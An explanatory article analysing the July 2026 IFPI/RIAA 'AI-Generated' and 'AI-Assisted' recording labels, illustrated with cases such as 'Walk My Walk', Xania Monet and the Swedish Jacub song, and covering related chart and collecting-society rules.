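# The "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted" labels for sound recordings announced by IFPI and the RIAA in July 2026

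## What the two labels say

On 10 July 2026, eight music organisations, led by the record industry bodies IFPI and RIAA, announced two voluntary labels for sound recordings, "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted". The labels are meant to show people on streaming services whether a recording was made with generative AI, and roughly how much was used. AI-Generated is for recordings whose creative elements came entirely or primarily from generative AI. AI-Assisted is for recordings that humans substantially made, with some expressive elements from generative AI. Both labels cover only the recording, so if a chatbot writes a song's words and tune but people sing and play it, the recording gets neither label.

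### Recordings, compositions and metadata

That last point depends on the difference between a sound recording and a composition. A sound recording is one recorded performance. A composition is the song itself, its melody and harmony, and it can have hundreds of recordings. *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts* (McGuirk, 2026) reports that an Australian producer made a new version of Madonna's hit "Like a Prayer" with AI-generated vocals and drums. The composition is decades older than the software, but only the vocals and drums on the new recording matter for labeling.

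Generative AI here means software that produces new audio, text or images from patterns learned from existing examples. It can produce a vocal that nobody sang, or a whole track from a prompt (a typed description of the music the user wants). Ordinary studio software processes existing sound. A reverb effect, for example, adds an echo to a recorded voice. AI tools now also exist for mixing (balancing the parts of a recording) and mastering (preparing the finished track for release), so the distinction is not clear-cut.

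Artists and record labels usually send recordings to streaming services such as Spotify and Apple Music through a company called a distributor, along with metadata such as the title and credits. The metadata can include a disclosure, which is a statement by the artist, label or distributor that someone used AI. A body called DDEX sets the industry's standards for exchanging this metadata. The distributor Label Engine, for instance, asks its clients during the release process whether they used generative AI in the audio files or the artwork (*Does this release contain any AI generated music*).

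If the artist doesn't disclose the use of AI, the distributor has nothing to pass on, and the service will know only if it runs detection software, which analyses the audio and estimates whether AI generated it. For this reason, the law firm Venable (2026) argued that a disclosure should accompany a piece of music from its creation to the credits a listener sees, without anyone having to re-enter it.

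### The eight organisations

Five of the eight represent record companies. IFPI represents more than 8,000 worldwide, and the RIAA several hundred in the United States. The other three represent independents. A2IM has over 600 American labels, and WIN connects independent trade associations internationally. IMPALA represents over 6,000 companies in Europe, according to its edition of the joint text, *Music Community Introduces New Labelling Programme to Distinguish Generative AI* (2026).

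SAG-AFTRA represents about 160,000 American performers and media professionals, including singers and recording artists. The Grammys, the awards organisation also known as the Recording Academy, describes itself as a movement of 30,000 songwriters, performers, producers and engineers. The last of the eight, the Human Artistry Campaign, is a coalition that lobbies on AI and creative work, with more than 180 member organisations in 34 countries.

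No streaming service is among them, nor is any organisation that deals mainly with songs, although songwriters do belong to the Grammys and to the campaign's coalition. Schmahl notes in *AI Labeling* that lyrics and compositions have their own trade organisations, which the record industry's announcements do not mention. This may help explain why the labels cover only recordings, which are what record companies make and sell.

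IFPI's *Music Community Introduces New Labeling Program to Distinguish Generative AI* (2026), the joint announcement, gives the reasons for acting in July. The streaming service Deezer had reported in April that 44% of the new music it received was AI-generated, and Apple Music had said that more than a third of uploads were "100% AI". More artists were also trying out AI in their own work. RIAA head Mitch Glazier told the Wall Street Journal that plenty of fans are happy to hear AI music as long as they can tell when a real person is involved, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Record industry proposes AI labeling system for streaming platforms*. Whether the definitions let listeners tell this is a fair test of them.

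### The two definitions

AI-Generated applies where generative AI produced "the entirety or the primary portion of the creative elements of the recording". IFPI and its partners give three examples and join them with "or", so that any one is enough:

- a lead vocal performance that AI generated;
- a key instrumental performance that AI generated;
- music that came entirely from a prompt.

AI-Assisted applies when humans substantially created the recording and it "expresses human creativity", but generative AI was used for "some expressive elements". Humans must also have performed "the lead vocal and primary instruments". The label has no examples, so readers have to work out what it covers by ruling out what counts as AI-Generated.

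The suggested icon for AI-Generated is a black tile with "AI" in white capitals, and the one for AI-Assisted is a white tile with a lower-case "ai". Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Music Is Already Here* compared them to the parental advisory sticker that has marked explicit lyrics for more than 35 years. The icons would sit in a similar place, and a listener could take them in as quickly. But listeners would first have to learn what the difference between "AI" and "ai" means, while "explicit" is an ordinary word they already know.

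Each label applies to one recording, so tracks on the same album can be labeled differently, and an artist is not labeled for using AI once. The label covers the whole track without identifying which part AI produced, so a listener who sees the black tile cannot tell from it whether software produced the voice or the guitar.

The labels do not cover lyrics, composition, music videos or cover art "at this point". The eight organisations expect the labels to change with technology and legal requirements, and say they hope to offer fans more information later. Schmahl pointed out that a piece of music could therefore be "entirely invented by an AI model" and still need no label, provided humans sing and play it. He called this gap hard to justify in a scheme meant to provide transparency. The objection is a good one if the purpose is to tell fans how a song came about. It is weaker against Glazier's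 narrower aim of showing when a real person is involved, since real people are performing in Schmahl's example.

### From wording to questions

IFPI and its partners call their text "high-level guidelines" and set out no procedure for applying it. The wording does suggest one, though. An artist or label deciding how to mark a track could ask, in this order:

1. Did anyone use generative AI in the sound recording itself, leaving aside lyrics, composition, video and cover art? If not, there is no label.
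2. Did the entire recording come from a prompt? If so, it is AI-Generated.
3. Did AI generate the lead vocal performance? If so, it is AI-Generated.
4. Did AI generate a key instrumental performance? If so, it is AI-Generated.
5. Did AI produce the primary portion of the creative elements in some other way? If so, it is AI-Generated.
6. Did AI produce some expressive element, while humans performed the lead vocal and primary instruments and substantially created the recording? If so, it is AI-Assisted.

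The fifth question is needed because the three examples are not exhaustive. A recording could pass the second, third and fourth questions and still come mostly from software. If a track gets through all six questions without a label, it is usually because AI did something too slight to count as expressive. Occasionally, it is because the track fits neither definition.

The order is an interpretation, but it is hard to avoid considering AI-Assisted last. That label requires that humans performed the lead vocal, so a recording with a generated lead vocal doesn't qualify, however much other human work it contains. There is no point in considering the label before establishing whether the lead vocal and main instruments were generated.

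### One song with different parts generated

In a hypothetical song, a singer performs the lead vocal, and a guitarist plays the riff and all the chords throughout. A drummer keeps a steady beat, and a backing choir joins for the choruses. A human wrote the words and the tune.

| What generative AI produces | Label the recording would fall under |
|---|---|
| Nothing | None |
| The choir | AI-Assisted |
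| The drums | AI-Assisted, if the drums are not "key" |
| The choir and the drums | AI-Assisted, on the same condition |
| The guitar | AI-Generated |
| The lead vocal | AI-Generated |
| Everything, from one prompt | AI-Generated |
| The words and the tune, which humans then perform | None |

The song gets the AI-Assisted label when the choir becomes synthetic, and the label changes to AI-Generated when the guitar does. The definitions give weight to the most prominent performers, so the number of human parts doesn't determine the label. The song would fall under AI-Generated if only the guitar were generated, even though three of the four parts would still be human. It would probably stay AI-Assisted if the choir and drums were both generated, which would leave only two human parts.

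The replacements can also run in the other direction, starting with the version that came entirely from a prompt. If a human singer records the lead vocal, the song is still labeled AI-Generated because the guitar is synthetic. When a guitarist replaces the guitar, the label changes to AI-Assisted. It stays the same when a real drummer replaces the drums, because the choir is still synthetic, and disappears only when human voices replace the choir. A recording doesn't always pass through AI-Assisted, however. If a producer starts with the all-human version and replaces only the lead vocal with a synthetic one, the song goes from no label directly to AI-Generated.

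The drums are hard to classify. In this song they keep time, and most people would say that the guitar matters more. In a dance track built around the same drum part, the drums would plausibly be a key instrumental performance, which would put the recording under AI-Generated. The software and the drum audio are the same in both cases, so someone has to judge how important the drums are to the arrangement.

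### Words without definitions

The announcement does not define "key", which appears in the first definition, or "primary", which appears in both. A part can be one without being the other, although the natural reading is that the parts humans must play for AI-Assisted are exactly those that trigger AI-Generated when software plays them. Suppose the invented song has an eight-bar saxophone solo that everyone remembers. The solo is arguably a key performance, but the saxophone is hardly a primary instrument if it plays for only twenty seconds. If AI generates the solo, the recording matches an example under AI-Generated and also meets every stated condition of AI-Assisted. AI-Generated is the safer choice because the example is explicit, but an artist could also cite the text to justify AI-Assisted.

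A different problem with "the primary portion" is that no one has said how to measure it. If the invented song also had bass, strings, keyboards and percussion, and AI generated these along with the drums and the choir, AI would have made six of the eight parts. But measured by prominence, the human singer and guitarist would have made most of the recording. The examples lean towards prominence, since a single lead vocal is enough to decide the label, and that would make the song AI-Assisted. Reasonable people could disagree about whether humans "substantially" created it.

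IFPI and the RIAA also do not explain what counts as an "expressive" element, or whether the "expressive elements" in one definition are the same as the "creative elements" in the other. A choir is presumably expressive, but a faint synthetic hum under the verse may not be, in which case the recording needs no label.

The wording is also hard to apply to instrumental music. AI-Assisted requires that humans performed the lead vocal, and a piano piece has no lead vocal. The label cannot sensibly have been meant to exclude all instrumental music, so the condition must apply only to parts the recording has. The choice of label then depends on what "key" and "primary" mean. This is easy for a piano solo, which would fall under AI-Generated if AI generates the piano. It is harder for electronic music, where a producer may program a dozen synthesiser lines note by note and play none of them. If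 that producer adds one generated texture, the label depends on whether programming counts as performing. On a strict reading it does not, so AI-Assisted is unavailable, but AI-Generated does not fit either because AI supplied very little. On a looser reading it does, and the recording is AI-Assisted, which is surely the intended result.

AI can also generate only part of the lead vocals. The example under AI-Generated refers to a lead vocal performance generated by AI. It does not address a duet between a singer and a synthetic voice, or a human lead vocal with one AI-generated verse.

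### "Wholly AI recordings"

Before the definitions, IFPI and its partners say the labels will help listeners distinguish "wholly AI recordings" from those in which human artists used AI "in limited ways". These are two ends of a range, and the definition of AI-Generated covers the first end and much of the middle. A recording of a four-piece band playing live in a studio behind a generated singer is not wholly AI, but it would fall under AI-Generated. So would the new version of "Like a Prayer", if its generated vocals include the lead, although people wrote the song.

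Where the summary and the definition conflict, the definition should take precedence, since someone filling in a form would have to apply it. But people are more likely to remember the summary. Glazier said fans wanted to know whether a human performed, and a listener who takes the black tile to mean that no human did will sometimes be wrong.

The Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA), which runs Australia's official charts, has the same mismatch in its documents. On 25 August, ARIA (2026) announced that "wholly AI-generated tracks" would no longer be eligible for its charts and that it would use the July definitions to identify them. Under those definitions, a generated lead vocal is enough for a track to be labelled "AI-Generated", and ARIA's FAQ confirms that such a vocal makes a track ineligible.

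### Mixing, mastering and later guidance

The announcement gives no examples under AI-Assisted, so some journalists supplied their own. ArtistDirect's *Global Music Industry Launches AI-Generated Music Labels* (2026) listed "arrangement, mixing, or sound design", none of which appears in the announcement. Mixing may not qualify, because balancing the volume of human performances is not obviously an expressive element in the intended sense. Arrangement, or deciding which instruments play what, is close to composition, which the labels don't cover. Sound design could qualify if the AI produces a sound that people notice. The article also places the tags in the data that services use to calculate royalties, but the announcement doesn't mention royalties.

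A second article, ArtistDirect's *RIAA and IFPI Launch Voluntary AI-Labeling System for Music Tracks* (2026), makes the opposite mistake by limiting AI-Generated to tracks that AI produced entirely from a text prompt, which is only the last of the three examples. The labels are voluntary, and there is none for recordings made without AI, but the article describes a framework that will mark every track.

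None of the eight organisations appears to have published a longer version of the guidelines since July. The most detailed guidance comes from ARIA, which had to decide real cases for its charts. It sorts recordings into three groups, where the July text has two. AI-generated recordings are ineligible, even if humans mix, master or edit them. AI-assisted recordings are eligible, such as those with AI backing vocals under a human lead, or with AI playing a few of the non-primary instruments. Under that guidance, the invented song with the synthetic choir is AI-Assisted, as the July wording suggests.

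The third group covers uses that ARIA regards as negligible: AI mastering, stem separation (splitting a finished recording into its parts), AI drum machines, short AI samples in the background, AI instrument sounds that a person then plays, and effects such as reverb. The reasoning is that nobody would normally disclose these functions if another automatic tool had performed them. This principle is sensible and resolves most of the worry about mixing. But the generated drums in the invented song could get no label if they count as the output of a drum machine, AI-Assisted if they count as a minor instrument, or AI-Generated if they count as a key performance.

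This guidance is limited evidence of what the labels mean. It is used to decide which recordings may enter a chart, and a use of AI can be too small to exclude a track but still worth disclosing to a listener. ARIA is also not one of the eight, although it supports the labels and worked with IFPI on its chart rules. Its definitions page keeps the July wording almost unchanged, but its answers to common questions are stricter, describing an AI-assisted recording as one that humans created "almost entirely", with AI used "in a minor way". The version of the invented song with six synthetic parts out of eight might pass as substantially human, but it could hardly meet this stricter description.

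Two other sets of chart rules refer to the labels without clarifying them. On 30 July IFPI (2026) published principles for official charts around the world, under which a recording that uses generative AI must be "substantially human made" and consumers must be told of that use in line with any applicable law or industry labelling standard. The principles also leave open how much is substantial. In Germany the record industry association BVMI (2026) requires anyone seeking a chart place to disclose how AI was used in the composition, production, voice or sound design. This goes further than the labels do, since a song that AI composed and humans performed would need a disclosure for the German charts but no label on a streaming service.

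### When there is no label

An unlabelled track was not necessarily made without AI. A track can lack a label for at least three reasons. Its makers may have used no generative AI. They may have used AI only for things the labels do not cover, such as writing all the lyrics or making the cover art. Or they may have used AI to generate the lead vocal and nobody disclosed it, since artists, record labels and distributors flag AI use voluntarily.

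Unlabelled songs may also include those with minor uses of AI, such as mastering, if others follow ARIA in treating these uses as negligible. Listeners cannot tell these cases apart from the labels alone. The scheme also has no label for human work, so a track made without AI looks the same as one whose maker did not disclose using it.

The service might also not display the labels. In July the eight organisations promised only that the labels would be available "in the near future", and the Digital Media Association, which represents Spotify, Apple and other streaming companies, did not say whether its members would adopt them, according to Music Business Worldwide.

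## A generated song later recorded by a singer

One recording of a song can fall under the AI-Generated label while another needs no label. "Walk My Walk", a country song, came out in October 2025 under the name Breaking Rust, a fictional singer whose voice and image came from generative AI. The following month Blanco Brown, a human singer who thought the voice resembled his own, released a version he had recorded with a band. His recording would need no label, even if AI wrote all the lyrics and music.

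### The Breaking Rust recording

"Walk My Walk" appeared on an EP called *Resilient*, according to Holler's *Who the Heck is Breaking Rust?* (2025). AP's *AI country hit 'Walk My Walk' built on Blanco Brown's sound* reports that Apple Music and Spotify list Aubierre Rivaldo Taylor as the song's writer and producer. Taylor has the same credits for Defbeatsai, an AI-generated act with sexually explicit country songs. AP also found that Abraham Abushmais, who co-wrote a couple of songs on Blanco Brown's 2019 album, is the listed developer of Echo, an AI music app that one of Defbeatsai's Instagram pages promoted. Abushmais did not respond to AP's request for comment.

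Neither man appears to have publicly described the software or prompts behind the track. Whiskey Riff, a country music site, called it "a complete AI creation all around", while *AI-Made 'Walk My Walk' Holds No. 1 on Billboard's Country Digital Sales*, a summary by the aggregator Particle News, described AI's precise role as uncertain. Press reports agree that the voice is synthetic, which matters most for the label. Whiskey Riff found no mention of AI on Breaking Rust's social media profile, which advertised "Outlaw Country" and "Soul Music for Us".

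In *Blanco Brown on AI, Authenticity, and "Walk My Walk"*, an interview Nickels published in February 2026, Brown said he suspects that someone typed his name into a generator, perhaps along with other singers' names. The link to Abushmais makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, and Brown also said that the voice couldn't match his own. In the joint announcement from IFPI and its partners, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA said that AI should not imitate artists without consent and fair pay. But the July labels would not help a listener identify such imitation, because a track that imitates a real singer gets the same label as one that imitates nobody.

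The track reached No. 1 on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart for the week of 8 November 2025. By the middle of the month it had more than 3.6 million streams on Spotify and was in the iTunes top 10 for all genres, according to CFJC Today's *AI Country Song Hits Number One On Billboard Chart* (2025). The streams are better evidence that the song had an audience, because the Billboard chart counts only paid downloads, which few people still buy. Backstage Country (2025) reported estimates of around 3,000 sales, and Particle News reported about 2,500, citing the data company Luminate.

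### Brown's recording

Brown's version came out in late November. He told his interviewer that he added a band, produced the music and recorded the song in his kitchen. He hadn't learned it, so he recorded it line by line. His producers and engineers were all human, according to TMZ's *Country Singer Blanco Brown Proclaims A.I. Songs Have No Heart, Feeling* (2025). Brown says he created his version more or less from scratch, so he does not call it a cover.

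Brown also said that he had never used AI to make music. The only use he mentioned was in a video, where AI gave him a cyborg's face, and the labels do not cover videos. These details come from Brown, who has an interest in presenting his version as the human one, but nobody seems to have contradicted him. AP reported that he was planning another version with new lyrics and a new arrangement.

### From a prompt to a song

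Suno and Udio, which AP describes as the two most popular song generators, let people make whole songs by describing a genre, a vocal style and some ideas for the lyrics. Someone who wanted a song like "Walk My Walk" might type "gritty outlaw country, stomping beat, raspy male voice, about refusing to back down". Designs differ, but a typical generator then works in several steps.

If the user hasn't supplied lyrics, a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) first writes them from the description and divides them into verses and choruses.

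The lyrics and the description of the style then go to a second model, which produces the sound. The developer trained this model on a very large collection of recordings and text about them. The major record companies sued Suno and Udio for allegedly training on their recordings without permission. Universal has since settled with Udio, and Warner has made a deal with Suno.

Raw audio is too detailed for such a model to handle easily. At CD quality, a three-minute song consists of nearly eight million numbers for each stereo channel. Other software therefore compresses the audio into a much shorter sequence of codes, each representing a fraction of a second of sound. At 50 steps per second, a three-minute song has 9,000 steps.

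During training, the model learns to predict the next step from the lyrics, the style and the steps before it. To make a new song, it predicts the first step, uses that to predict the second, and so on. At each step it calculates how likely each possible code is and picks one partly at random, so the same prompt gives a different song every time. Other generators use a method called diffusion, which starts with random noise and removes a little at a time until what remains is music that fits the prompt. With either method, the software then converts the compressed version back into audio.

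The model usually generates the singing and the accompaniment together. The user doesn't have to specify any notes, because the model has learned from its training recordings how a raspy country singer tends to deliver a line over a stomping beat. A human songwriter normally writes a song before anyone records it, but the model produces the melody and the performance at the same time. The two become separate only when someone like Brown learns the song and sings it again.

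The user then listens to the result. They can reject it and try again, change the description, rewrite a line of the lyrics, make the song longer or regenerate a single section. They can also split the track into vocals and instruments and edit these in ordinary studio software. Some people type one sentence and publish the result unchanged, while others spend weeks on a track.

### Selection and editing

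Suppose the maker of "Walk My Walk" generated 300 versions, rewrote the chorus lyrics six times, joined the best verse from one version to the best chorus from another, and mixed the result by hand. This work would not change the label. The recording might no longer count as music that came entirely from a prompt, but AI would still have generated the lead vocal, which is enough for AI-Generated. The labels do not cover the new chorus lyrics, and human mixing and editing also earn no credit under ARIA's chart guidance.

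The labels depend mainly on who performed, so choosing among 300 generated versions does not change a track's label. Similarly, a producer who picks the best of 20 takes by a human singer does not become the singer. This may still seem harsh, because choosing is a real part of making records, and a good producer may be valuable mainly for knowing which take to keep. But a label based on the number of attempts would be impractical, because only the user knows how many there were. The drawback is that a track made from a one-sentence prompt and a track made over several weeks get the same label.

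Replacing the generated performances can change the label, but a new vocal alone might not be enough. If Brown had sung over the original generated backing track, his version would probably still be AI-Generated, because a key instrumental performance would be synthetic. Brown says he replaced everything. If so, the recording contains no generative AI and needs no label, and the same would be true of his planned version with new lyrics.

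### Whether the labels should cover songs

Brown's version is close to the case Schmahl complained about, in which humans perform a piece that AI invented and no label applies. Steve Canfield of the website Song Cage made the same objection at greater length in Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026). He argues that the new rules only test whether the recording is human, so listeners can find out who sang a song but not who wrote it. He doesn't believe songwriting was too difficult to include, because Apple Music had introduced a tag for AI-generated compositions and lyrics four months earlier. He reads the words "at this point" in the announcement as an admission that leaving songs out was a choice.

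One statement in the announcement supports his case. Harvey Mason jr., who runs the Grammys, said that the initiative keeps "creativity, authorship, and artistic intent" at the center of every song. But listeners can't learn anything about the authorship of "Walk My Walk" from the absence of a label on Brown's recording.

Canfield also gives the best reply to his own objection. Generated audio contains traces that software can find, and Billboard uses a detector built by Deezer to identify AI tracks on its charts. Chord progressions and lyrics contain no such traces. If a songwriter says she wrote the words herself, nobody can prove from the words alone that a chatbot wrote them. A label for songs would therefore apply mainly to writers who admitted using AI, while those who hid it would run almost no risk of getting caught.

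This argument is strong but not conclusive. The July labels also rely on voluntary disclosure, and Apple has a tag for compositions even though it cannot verify the tag from the audio. A disclosure rule can be useful even if some people lie. Still, people who hide a generated vocal risk being caught by detection software, a risk they don't run with a generated lyric.

Covers also pose a practical problem, as Brown's version shows. He can say exactly how he made his recording, but he has no way of knowing who or what wrote the chorus. Anyone who records someone else's song would have to take the writer's word for it. That information would have to reach everyone who records the song, including people the writer has never met.

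A label for songs would need its own threshold, because writers can use AI to suggest a rhyme, finish a verse or turn a rough idea into a demo. According to Billboard's *Country Update* (2025), some country songwriters were already working with Suno before Breaking Rust reached the charts. Human singers may well have recorded some of the resulting songs. Deciding which songs are primarily AI-generated would be at least as hard as deciding which instrumental performances are "key".

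The eight organisations mainly represent record companies and performers, who know how a recording was made and control its metadata. They know much less about how a song was created, and songwriters and publishers might reasonably object if record companies set the rules for them. Listeners, however, have no reason to care which trade body is responsible for what.

Leaving songs out would become misleading if a streaming service or record company presented an unlabelled track as "human-made", because Brown's recording could then be described that way even though its song was entirely generated. Canfield's objection is stronger against IFPI's chart principles, which do use the phrase "substantially human made".

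### What collecting societies accept

Songwriters and publishers receive royalties through collecting societies when broadcasters, streaming services and venues use their songs. On 28 October 2025, in the same month that "Walk My Walk" came out, the US societies ASCAP and BMI and the Canadian society SOCAN announced that members could register songs partly generated with AI, but not songs that AI created entirely. They define a partly generated song as one that combines AI-generated musical content with human authorship, according to BMI (2025).

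Canfield says this puts the line for songs at 100 percent, which suggests that any human contribution would be enough, but the detailed rules are stricter. BMI's *Work Registration Terms and Conditions* require at least one human writer and enough human expression for the song to qualify for US copyright, which is decided case by case. SOCAN requires a song to reflect its author's own skill and judgement, and warns that slightly modifying a generated song is unlikely to be enough. Someone who changed two words of a generated song could probably not register it, but someone who composed the music and used AI for the lyrics could, provided the human input was substantial.

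Editing the words of a generated song can therefore affect whether the song can be registered without changing the recording's label. If the maker of "Walk My Walk" substantially rewrote the words, SOCAN's rules might allow them to register the song, but the Breaking Rust recording would still fall under AI-Generated because its voice is synthetic.

SOCAN adds to the confusion by using the same terms, "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted", for songs rather than recordings. If a songwriter wrote a song without AI and made a demo with an AI singer, SOCAN would accept the song as an ordinary human work, because its registrations do not cover recordings. The demo, if released, would fall under the July AI-Generated label. If AI wrote the whole song that Brown recorded, SOCAN would class the song as AI-Generated and refuse to register it, but his recording would need no label.

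Under the current rules, a streaming service cannot find out whether AI helped to write a song by looking it up at a collecting society. SOCAN does not require members to disclose how they used AI, so a registered song might contain a great deal of generated material or none. It does withhold royalties while it investigates a song it suspects is entirely generated. BMI can suspend payments, remove a song or end a writer's membership over false statements. The MLC, which handles certain streaming royalties for songwriters in the United States, also rejects entirely generated songs, but it doesn't judge whether a particular song has enough human authorship.

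South Korea's collecting society, KOMCA, went further, saying in 2025 that it would refuse any song that involved AI at all until legal standards were clearer, according to Complete Music Update's *North American collecting societies open door to "partially AI-generated" musical works* (2025). Under that rule, a writer who used AI for one line would be treated the same as someone who generated the entire song.

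These rules could also decide who earns money from Brown's recording. When a singer records another person's song, the songwriter is normally due royalties. If Taylor contributed enough to "Walk My Walk" for copyright, he might earn something from Brown's version. If AI wrote everything, the song would generally have no copyright and he would have nothing to register. Brown's planned rewrite would be more complicated. *Songwriting 2.0*, an article in Loyola Law School's entertainment law review, notes that the societies and the US Copyright Office have not addressed derivative works, which are new works based on existing ones.

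### Uploads and listening

Few generated tracks do as well as "Walk My Walk". Streaming services receive huge numbers of them, but they make up very little of what people play. The latest Deezer figures are in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks* (Alston, 2026) reports Apple's figures, which Apple Music vice president Oliver Schusser gave in April 2026.

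| | Deezer, October 2026 | Apple Music, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new uploads | More than 50% on peak days | More than a third of monthly uploads |
| Share of listening | 1–3% of streams | Less than 0.5% |

Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully generated tracks a day in October. These tracks' share of its uploads has risen since April, when Deezer reported 44%, although a figure for peak days is likely to be higher than an average. The comparison with Apple needs the same caution because Apple's figure covers whole months and is more than half a year old.

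Deezer's and Apple's listening figures probably differ less than they appear to. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of fully generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. Fraudsters typically use software to play tracks repeatedly and collect royalties. If the 85% rate also applied to the latest figures, genuine plays of generated tracks would make up about 0.15% to 0.45% of all Deezer streams, in line with Apple's figure. This is a rough calculation, because the fraud rate is a maximum and comes from an earlier year. Deezer also leaves generated tracks out of its recommendations, which presumably reduces how often people hear them.

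Fully generated tracks can make up a low share of streams and still reach many people. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October, nearly 57% already had at least one fully generated track in their playlists. That figure counts a person with one such track among a thousand the same as a person who listens to nothing else.

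All these figures are for generated recordings, so they would exclude Brown's version of "Walk My Walk" and any other generated song that humans sang and played. Deezer's detector works on audio, so it could not find such songs, and there seems to be no reliable estimate of how many there are.

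## A human lyricist with an AI-generated singer

Unlike Blanco Brown, who sang a song that software may have written, Telisha Jones writes the lyrics and uses software to generate the vocals. Her recordings, released as Xania Monet, would be labeled AI-Generated, because a generated lead vocal is enough for that label, however much of the writing is human. The label would also apply to "Jag vet, du är inte min" ("I know, you're not mine"), a Swedish hit by an invented singer called Jacub. IFPI's Swedish branch barred the song from the national chart in January 2026, and in July a group of record companies called for similar rules around the world.

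### Telisha Jones and Xania Monet

Jones, a poet from Mississippi, launched Xania Monet in 2025. That November she showed Gayle King of CBS Mornings how she makes a track. She pastes one of her poems into Suno and describes the sound she wants, such as a slow R&B song with a soulful female voice. Suno generates the melody, the singing and the accompaniment.

"How Was I Supposed to Know?" topped Billboard's R&B Digital Song Sales chart, and in the autumn of 2025 it entered the Adult R&B Airplay chart, which counts radio plays. Billboard had reported that Jones signed with the company Hallwood Media after bids of up to $3 million.

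Jones told King that Monet is an extension of herself and that AI is an instrument. She denied taking a shortcut, saying she still puts in the work. That is a fair description of the writing, and her account of where the words come from is plausible. One could argue about whether a track counts as "entirely prompt-generated" when the prompt contains a whole poem, but the label doesn't depend on the answer, because software also generated the lead vocal.

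### Jacub and the Swedish chart

"Jag vet, du är inte min" is a folk-pop song about lost love, with finger-picked acoustic guitar. It reached No. 1 on Spotify's Swedish chart and had more than 6.3 million plays when Music Business Worldwide's *AI-created track blocked from Sweden’s Official Charts* reported its ban from the official charts. Journalists had noticed that Jacub had no tour dates, media appearances or significant social media profile, according to MyJoyOnline's *Song banned from Swedish charts for being AI creation* (2026).

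One of them, Emanuel Karlsten, looked the song up at STIM, the Swedish collecting society for songwriters, and found five registered authors. Four were connected to Stellar, a Danish music publisher: two of its co-founders, an intern and an illustrator who makes AI images. The fifth was a Jacob Berg, whose name inspired Jacub's. Karlsten also found that the Stellar team had registered a song by Ingrid Eikeland, apparently another generated singer, and concluded that the company was testing the Norwegian market with her and the Swedish one with Jacub.

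Stellar acknowledged that AI generated Jacub's voice and "parts of the music", according to Piracy Monitor's *Sweden's music charts banned an AI-created song*. It does not seem to have said which parts, so it is unclear whether a person played the guitar. The five names show who claims to have written the song, but not who wrote which lyrics or how much help they had from software. The human lyricist is therefore much better documented in Jones's case than in Jacub's.

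In their defence, the makers told Karlsten that they were experienced songwriters and producers who had spent late nights and a good deal of money on the music, not an anonymous tech company that had "pressed a button". They distinguished their work from the "slop" that others upload in bulk, and said that they had used no paid advertising. They argued that anyone can generate a song that nobody plays, but that it is hard to keep making songs people return to. They also denied having named the Swedish singer Albin Lee Meldau in their prompts.

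Much of this may be true, but choosing and shaping generated music would not change the label here, just as it would not for "Walk My Walk". Canfield observed in *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* that the team defended the writing but not the vocal. That is slightly oversimplified, since Music Business Worldwide also quotes Stellar as claiming "full creative control" over the whole process. But Stellar never claimed that a person sang, and under the July wording that decides the label. If the guitar is also generated, that is a second reason for the same label.

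IFPI Sweden used a different test. Its head, Ludvig Werner, said that a "mainly AI-generated" song has no right to a place on the chart. Unlike the July definition, this test requires weighing the AI contribution against the human one, but Werner does not appear to have explained how his organisation weighed the voice against the five authors' work. If humans had written every word of the Jacub song and played every instrument, and only the voice were synthetic, the recording would still fall under AI-Generated, but its makers could reasonably have told Werner that it was mainly human.

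Spotify left the track on its own chart. According to MyJoyOnline, Billboard held at the time that charts reflect what listeners like, so a generated track qualifies if it has enough sales, streams or airplay. Monet could therefore enter the American charts, while Jacub was excluded from the Swedish one.

### Whether the label undersells the writer

Jones's track gets the black tile because she used Suno. If she had hired a singer and a band, the recording would need no label, even though her own contribution could have been exactly the same. This seems unfair to a writer whose words may be the main reason people like the song. The label's name makes it worse, because a fan who sees "AI-Generated" beside a ballad about someone's life will probably assume that a chatbot made up the life as well.

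The opposing argument is that a label on a recording should describe what people hear. Most listeners will take a generated voice for a person's unless they are told otherwise. The label corrects that mistake, and it would stop doing so if a recording with a generated singer could be labeled AI-Assisted because its lyrics were good. The scheme is also consistent, since it doesn't label Brown's recording differently if AI wrote his song, and it would be odd to label Jones's differently because a human wrote hers.

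Giving credit for the words would also be hard to police because, as Canfield said, nobody can tell from lyrics alone whether a person wrote them.

The second argument is better, but it supports the label's definition more than its name. "AI vocals and music" would accurately describe a Monet track without implying that AI wrote Jones's lyrics. The July system has no such label. The nearest remedy is an ordinary songwriting credit, which could name Jones as the lyricist on a track that carries the black tile. But a listener would have to look for the credit and realise that an "AI-Generated" track can still credit a person.

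### The chart standards of July 2026

On 29 July 2026, nineteen days after the labels came out, eleven music companies proposed standards for deciding which recordings made with generative AI may enter the charts. Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules* lists them as the three majors (Universal, Sony and Warner) and Believe, BMG, Concord, Dirty Hit, Glassnote, HYBE, Mom+Pop and Partisan. IFPI adopted the standards the next day. The RIAA did not sign, and the companies' press release mentioned neither IFPI nor the RIAA.

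A chart should leave out a recording developed with generative AI if there is "reason to believe" that it fails any of six conditions:

- the AI services behind it are authorised and lawful;
- it is substantially human made;
- it raises no concerns about manipulated streams or charts;
- it complies with the law, including copyright and personality rights;
- its release does not breach the terms of the AI service;
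- streaming services tell consumers about the AI use, in line with any applicable law or industry labelling standard.

Only the second condition concerns how much of the recording AI made, so a track could meet the definition of AI-Assisted and still be ineligible. If a human singer and band add a choir from an unlicensed generator, their track fails the first condition, even though a choir from a licensed generator would sound the same. Complete Music Update's *Record labels come together to propose rules* (2026) notes that licensed tools are still a small minority. Charts would need to know which tools an artist used, and artists would need a reliable list of the permitted ones.

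Such a list would be hard to write. Suno, for example, has a deal with Warner, but in July Universal and Sony were still suing it, so record companies that signed the same standards might disagree about whether Jones's tool is authorised. The majors also want AI services to keep users' creations inside the service. Under the fifth condition, a track that someone moved to Spotify despite such a restriction would be ineligible even if the AI service had every licence it needed.

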